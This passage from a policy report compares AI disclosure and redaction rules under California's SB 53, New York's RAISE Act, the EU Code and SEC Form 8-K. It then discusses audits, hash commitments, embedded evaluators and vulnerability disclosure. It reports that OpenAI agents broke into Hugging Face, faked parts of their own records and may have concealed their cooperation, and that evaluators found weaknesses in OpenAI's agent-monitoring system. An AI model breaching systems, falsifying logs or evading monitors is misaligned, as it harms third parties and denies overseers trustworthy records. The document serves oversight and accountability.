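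Legislators write in the act's findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the act doesn't require controls of any particular strength. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the act "merely provides disclosure of intent". This is a little harsh, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, although it can avoid that risk by promising only what it is sure to do.

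### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53, including the grounds for redaction, the duty to justify redactions and the five-year retention period. This fits a pattern described in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which stricter state bills have failed while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have become law.

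Some of the differences could matter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which might give the state grounds to object to a vague one. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may consider rules requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The redaction clause covers only documents that developers publish, so the office could presumably ask for unredacted copies.

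Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but doesn't have to include anything about security.

An earlier version of the bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. For a model used for eight years, the developer would have kept the copy for at least 13 years. Under the final act, if the five years run from publication, the developer could destroy the unredacted copy three years before retiring that model.

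### The EU Code and Article 78

The EU Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can skip publication for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. They may also remove "sensitive commercial information" and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures. The publication rule doesn't require them to mark or justify what they removed.

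"Sensitive commercial information" may well cover more than trade secrets. A failed safety test is commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense, because customers who hear of it may go elsewhere.

Officials can see much more than the public. The European Commission's AI Office can ask a signatory for detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures. The signatory must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

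The AI Office can't freely share the information it receives, because the Code places that information under Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the authorities to respect confidentiality. The European Commission's *Recital 167* explains this duty's aim and lists intellectual property, trade secrets, public and national security, and criminal and administrative proceedings among the interests that authorities should protect.

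In California, the public should learn that a developer has removed a passage, though perhaps no official has read it. Officials in the EU can read the removed passage, but the public may never learn that it existed.

### Reports after an incident

The two state acts and the EU Code also require reports when something goes wrong, but these go to officials. A frontier developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In New York it will have 72 hours. Neither state lets the public request the reports. Both will publish anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

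SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Signatories of the EU Code report any serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is injured.

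US securities rules require listed companies to publicly disclose each material cybersecurity incident. They do this under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form that tells investors about important events. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material (Goodwin, 2024), which means it could well affect a reasonable shareholder's decision to invest.

The filing should cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely impact, according to David Aaron, a lawyer who summarised guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the incident is plainly serious, a company can't wait to file until it has measured the damage. An SEC official advises companies in that position to file, state that the impact is still unknown, and amend the form later (reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of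 Cybersecurity Incidents*, 2024).

An instruction to Item 1.05 lets companies withhold specific or technical information about their planned response, security systems or possible weaknesses if disclosing it would impede the response or the repair. Suppose a listed American landlord used Version C and a thief diverted $40 million in deposits. The landlord would have to tell investors when the theft happened, roughly how much it lost and how the loss would affect the business. It could leave out the wording that got the thief's email past the filter.

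Item 1.05's exemption is narrower than SB 53's cybersecurity ground because it depends on an incident response, which eventually ends. SB 53 allows only necessary redactions, but it doesn't require developers to restore the passage once the danger has passed. Item 1.05's weakness is that it serves investors, and a leak that ruins a few hundred tenants might not be material to a large company's shareholders.

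### The four regimes compared

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act | Form 8-K, Item 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish a framework and a report on each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Disclose a material incident within four business days of judging it material |
| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Effectiveness of safety and security measures, sensitive commercial information | Technical detail that would impede the response or repair |
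| Justification | Describe and justify redactions as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | None required in public | None required |
| Who sees the full text | The developer keeps it for five years, with no duty to send it to officials | The same, but the state may make rules about sending frameworks | The AI Office, which must respect confidentiality | The company |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | None in the voluntary Code, but the AI Act provides for fines | Ordinary penalties under securities law |

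### A threshold, a failed test and an auditor's name

Suppose a large developer's filter blocks any request that scores above 0.9 for weapons content. The developer's framework allows at most 2% of expert attacks on the filter to succeed. An outside firm tries 500 attacks, and 35 of them (7%) succeed. The developer wants to keep the 0.9 threshold, the test result and the firm's name out of its public documents.

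The developer can keep the 0.9 score secret under all four regimes. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which are different from a filter's settings, so the developer needn't mention the score. If the number is already in the document, the developer should be able to remove it on public-safety grounds, for the same reason that the housing office hides its email filter's score. The RAISE Act requires more detail, which makes it slightly more likely that the number belongs in the framework, but the developer could still redact it. Under the EU Code, the developer could remove the number to keep the filter effective.

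The failed test is much harder to withhold in California. The developer has to summarise the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow its framework, and a test of the weapons filter probably belongs in that summary. It could redact the wording of the 35 successful attacks, but it would struggle to show that it needs to hide the 7% failure rate, since an attacker couldn't learn what to write from that figure. It could perhaps argue that the figure would attract attackers until it had repaired the filter, but the law doesn't allow redactions to avoid embarrassment. It would be making a false statement if it wrote that its safeguards met the standard in its framework.

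Under the EU Code, the public report needs only a high-level description of the results. A statement like "Some tests fell short of our target" might be enough, although the AI Office could ask for the full figures. A failed test isn't a cybersecurity incident, so it wouldn't trigger Item 1.05.

The developer can usually leave out the firm's name without redacting anything. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require it to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, so it could write that "an outside firm spent six weeks testing the filter". Leaving out the name makes it harder for readers to judge how independent the firm was. If the name already appears in a document the developer has to publish, the developer may have trouble justifying its removal, because a confidentiality clause in the firm's contract isn't a federal or state law and a name is seldom a trade secret.

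### Redactions and enforcement since January 2026

Nobody appears to have published a count of the redactions made under SB 53, and no individual redaction is well known. Developers may still have made some, but they may not often need to.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't specify how many people must approve access to unreleased weights. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it approaches the subject, so OpenAI could leave the number out from the start. A developer has to justify removing a passage, but doesn't have to justify never writing one. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic praised the law partly for preserving developers' flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

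The redaction notice on Anthropic's safeguards report predates SB 53, but its three reasons for withholding information can be compared with the grounds the law allows. Proprietary information would often qualify as a trade secret, and information that could help attackers fits the cybersecurity or public-safety ground. The third reason, that some analyses were still in progress, doesn't match any ground in the law. A developer could leave unfinished work out of a new document but would have difficulty redacting it from one that the law required.

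California has taken action against a developer over safety, though apparently not over a redaction. At the end of September, the Attorney General served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

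California sued OpenAI in mid-November. According to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

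These are allegations, and they don't reveal much about how courts will read the redaction clause. The state's complaint invokes public nuisance, a much older legal idea than SB 53, and concerns weak safeguards and misleading claims. The case may still affect how developers write their documents. A company that expects the state to compare its public claims with its internal records has reason both to make those claims accurate and to make fewer of them.

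### Whether the grounds are too broad

Critics of broad grounds for withholding information worry most about trade secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 of the EU AI Act favours companies, because they can often block access just by claiming confidentiality, while regulators must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", which the act doesn't define. In California, developers can publish a redacted document without an official approving the redactions first.

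The penalties also give developers little reason to avoid unjustified redactions. Suppose a developer can protect $20 million in sales by redacting a failed test without a good reason. If there is a 10% chance that the state finds out and wins the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the expected fine is $100,000. Even if the maximum fine were certain, it would be only 5% of the sales. Damage to the company's reputation might be a stronger deterrent, but that also depends on someone finding out.

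Martinez (2025) has the opposite worry, because developers often build and test their models with other companies' information, under contracts that forbid them to disclose it. She points out that SB 53 lets developers redact only the documents they publish, not what they must send to the state. California's legislators also found that incident reports and assessments of internal use could threaten public safety if the public saw them, so the state has to guard its copies.

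Limiting redactions to narrow grounds could expose defences. If SB 53 did not allow redactions for cybersecurity, a developer that described in detail how it protects model weights might have to publish the weak points too. It would probably write a vaguer description instead, which would be less useful to readers than a detailed document with two lines blacked out.

The case for letting developers withhold trade secrets is weaker, because this protects their business and not the public. Still, ending this exemption, or otherwise tightening the redaction rules, would do little about information that developers never write down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision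 authority.

It would probably help more to require specific commitments in the public text and to have an official read the passages that developers remove. New York's new office could use its rule-making powers to try this. It could ask for complete frameworks, compare them with the published versions and challenge redactions that seem unnecessary. The office would need a secure place to keep the documents and staff who can tell which details would be dangerous to publish and which would only embarrass the developer.

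## How outsiders can check unpublished controls

If New York's new office reads the passages that developers remove, it could check the controls described there and report its conclusion to the public without revealing the details. Smaller organisations, such as the housing office, can arrange a similar check.

### Four ways to check without publishing the configuration

| Method | Who sees the details | What others learn | Main weakness |
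|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential security audit | The auditor, and in part customers who agree not to pass the report on | The public usually learns only that an audit took place | The organisation usually chooses which systems the auditor examines |
| Regulator's demand for documents | Officials | Whatever the law lets officials publish | Officials often ask only after something has gone wrong |
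| Evaluators inside a developer | A few researchers, usually on the developer's own equipment | A report, from which the developer may remove passages | The developer decides what to show them |
| Published test results | The organisation and perhaps its testers | Everyone sees the results but not the settings | The settings in use may differ from the ones tested |

Software suppliers often share SOC 2 reports, which are audits written by accounting firms. A Type 1 report covers how well the supplier's controls were designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The housing office could ask its model supplier for a Type 2 report and read which controls had failed, but it couldn't show the report to tenants. The report also wouldn't cover Version C's permission to order refunds, because the office granted that itself.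 The office would need its own auditor to check that permission.

Regulators can check an organisation's unpublished controls without its consent. If the office is in the UK, the data protection regulator can order it to explain how it protects tenants' files. California's Attorney General has similarly demanded documents from OpenAI. But when a regulator is silent, tenants can't tell whether it found nothing wrong or never looked.

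Test results are the easiest of the four to publish, but they go out of date. The office's testers sent 200 attack emails to Version C in March. If someone loosened the filter in April, the published result would describe a system that no longer exists. The testers could keep a copy of the settings they tested, compare it with the live system's settings every few months, and publish only whether the two still match.

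### Committing to a document before publishing it

An organisation can also use a hash function to prove later that it hasn't rewritten a secret document. The function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two documents with the same SHA-256 hash.

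Suppose it is January, and the housing office doesn't want to reveal that nobody reads its security alerts at weekends until weekend cover starts on 1 March. It could proceed as follows:

1. The office writes down its monitoring hours and the date on which weekend cover will start.
2. It adds a long random value to the document and computes the hash of the whole text.
3. On 10 January it publishes the hash and sends a copy to the tenants' association, so that it can't quietly replace it.
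4. On 1 March it publishes the document, including the random value.
5. Anyone can run the same hash function on the document. If the result matches January's hash, the office hasn't changed the text.

The tenants then know that the office had written down the gap and its plan by 10 January. If a theft happens in February, the office can't invent the plan afterwards.

The random value is necessary because people can guess short documents. Suppose the office published the hash of "Staff approve refunds above £200" with no random value added. A thief who guessed the wording could try every whole-pound amount up to £10,000 and see which sentence gave the same hash. A laptop would do this in a fraction of a second. If the office adds 128 random bits, the thief has to guess those as well, which is as hard as guessing an encryption key of that length.

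A hash doesn't prove that the document is true. The office could commit to a false account of its monitoring, or to a list of settings that it never installed. It could also publish the hashes of two contradictory documents and later reveal only the more flattering one. If the office published a numbered list of hashes and promised to reveal every document on it by a stated date, outsiders could tell when one was withheld, but the hashes couldn't force the office to keep its promise.

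An auditor could help establish whether the document is true by comparing it with the live system and signing a public statement that includes the hash. When the office releases the document in March, tenants can check that it is the one she examined. A frontier developer could similarly publish a hash of its full safety framework alongside the redacted version. If the Attorney General demanded the full text three years later, the state could check that the developer had handed over the original.

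### How METR investigated the Hugging Face breach

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and limits of this work in unusual detail, which makes it useful for judging what such a review can achieve.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. They also could not run the main model involved,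 which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

The investigators therefore needed to know whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. OpenAI had first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler, broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and estimated that their transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points, but the estimate is much better evidence than the company's assurance.

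METR could not check everything this way. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. Agents had faked parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the breach. These agents missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. METR spot-checked their work and noticed no deliberate deception, but wasn't confident it would have detected any.

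Even so, the investigators could give preliminary answers to all seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. These included which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, and whether they cooperated and tried to conceal it. OpenAI had requested the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the dates the investigation covered, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of its own systems.

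The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The last two matter most for judging whether OpenAI's controls now match the risk. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said that a full investigation should look for the causes in training and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

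OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotes in the public version, and the investigators replaced some of the others with marked paraphrases. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. This helped readers judge how much the redactions mattered without seeing the redacted material.

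A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like the US National Transportation Safety Board's after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't volunteer it. But METR thanked OpenAI for its openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

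### Evaluators with an employee's access

An investigation after an incident comes too late to prevent it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing company Apollo Research, argues that testing only the finished model is also too late. Serious problems can arise while a developer is still using the model internally, and many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded testing, but the July breach, which happened during an internal test, supports the argument.

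METR and Redwood had already begun trying such an arrangement at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents, but only on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and gave the company a 61-page report. OpenAI told them it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

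The public got only a broad summary, in October. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the redactions independently. The pilot probably improved OpenAI's security, but it gave outsiders much less evidence of this than the Hugging Face report could have.

On 12 September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, it said it would let evaluators see deeply into the company and publish their evidence and conclusions.

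Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without permission. Only METR's six people are in the top tier, and they have company computers, office space and internal tools. They don't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

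The first result came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for one of the thresholds in the company's policy, but it does not cover how well the company protects its models. Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

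METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so outsiders can see roughly where evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

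For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR had been working on the assessment for months, so it may have started under older terms. The next report should show which terms apply in practice.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November for what it calls a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise because the evaluators don't get the same level of access as employees. He also notes that OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise, and did not mention that promise.

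### What the law will require

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in early July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that much of it follows the Californian and New York laws. The audit requirement applies to developers above the same revenue threshold as in California, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

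Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. A developer that promises little in its safety framework will find this part of the audit easier to pass.

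Accounts of the law differ on how much the public will see. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, lists both a summary and a redacted report to be published within 30 days and sent to state officials. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes only the summaries as public, with the redacted versions going to regulators. The difference matters because a summary might do little more than state compliance.

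California's AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must report the limits of each audit, including any gaps in the evidence or access they were given. But they deliver the report to the client, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it. Nor does it require developers to commission an audit. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

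In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own.

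| Measure | Legally binding | Public result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | On large developers, with audits from 2028 | None yet |
| California AB 1405 | On auditors, from 2029 | None yet |
| Anthropic's evaluators | No law requires them | METR's report on the speed of research |
| OpenAI's evaluators | No law requires them | A summary of the pilot, which began before Altman's pledge |
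| White House accord | No | None of its own |

So far, only the voluntary arrangements have produced anything that the public can read.

### Reports from people nobody invited

Outsiders also find flaws without any special access. Suppose a student finds a way to write an email that gets past Version C's filter. Under coordinated disclosure, she reports it privately to the housing office, which confirms the flaw and tells the company that makes the filter. They agree on a date, often about 90 days later, after which she may publish. This allows time for a repair, and without a deadline the company might keep putting it off, as Anderson's team often saw. The student can also publish a hash of her report on the first day so that she can later prove what she knew and when.

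A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. The organisation lists the systems people may test and the methods they may use, and usually promises not to sue anyone who follows the rules. Anthropic's public contest to break its filters worked in a similar way. Bounties attract many more testers than an organisation could employ, but they mostly find flaws that are visible from outside, so a tester would be unlikely to discover, for example, that nobody reads the alerts at weekends.

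Researchers complain that AI developers handle reports of flaws inconsistently. One company may pay for a report of a stolen password but exclude ways round its model's refusals from its programme, while another accepts reports of such workarounds only from people it has invited. The same prompt may work on several companies' models, so a researcher may have to deal with several sets of rules. She also risks losing her account, because her tests look like abuse.

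Confidentiality agreements are a more serious problem. If the student has to sign one to take part, she may be unable to warn the other developers or to tell the public that the flaw still exists a year later. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a similar concern among professional evaluators, that leading developers could have too much influence over independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling access.

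The developers have good reasons for some of this. A working method of getting weapons advice out of a model is dangerous once someone publishes it, and the flaw may have no complete fix, as David C suspects of prompt injection. It is also hard to tell an honest tester from a criminal who claims to be one. Evaluators inside a company see its trade secrets, and The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators will take this knowledge to rivals.

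These reasons justify withholding the exact wording of an attack and may justify a longer deadline than for ordinary software, but they don't justify indefinite silence. After the deadline, a researcher should at least be free to say that a flaw exists, how serious it is and whether the developer has fixed it.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Auditors usually depend on the organisations they check, if only for their fee. Suppose 70% of housing offices have strong controls, and every auditor passes 95% of those. If a strict auditor also passes 10% of the offices with weak controls, an office that passes has about a 96% chance of being strong:

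> 0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10) ≈ 0.96

If a lenient auditor passes 60% of offices with weak controls, the chance that a certified office has good controls is only about 79%, not much better than the 70% tenants could have assumed without an audit. An office with weak controls has a reason to choose the lenient auditor, and tenants can't tell from the certificate which kind it hired.

Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft, but the developer still chooses and hires them. Under California's act, a reasonable fee doesn't count as a conflict of interest. Auditors there may not check their own work, or assign anyone who, as the client's employee in the past year, had a significant role in the subject of the audit. They also may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned them from taking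 such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped this, so an auditor could apply to the client as soon as the audit ends unless other professional rules forbid it.

METR takes no payment from the developers it assesses, but it depends on them for access, and it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the breach. METR admits in a footnote that it knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to its credit, but it shows that refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent.

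Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank can't send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The arrangement would be closer to bank supervision if a public body chose the evaluators, paid them from a levy on all large developers, and decided what they examine.

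An evaluator's scope and right to publish may matter as much as whether they are paid. An unpaid evaluator who may examine only what the company suggests can miss the main weakness, while a paid one with a broad remit can find it but be barred from telling anyone. At a minimum, evaluators should be free to publish what they were not allowed to examine and whether the company removed anything important to their conclusions. METR could do both after the Hugging Face investigation. In the pilot at OpenAI, it could not independently disclose whether the company had removed anything important.

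The housing office could apply the same rules cheaply. It could let the tenants' association choose the tester from a list of three qualified firms, and name Version C's payment tool in the contract so that nobody can leave it out. The contract should also let the tester publish a one-page summary. The office may shorten the summary for security reasons, but only if the tester is allowed to say that the office shortened it.
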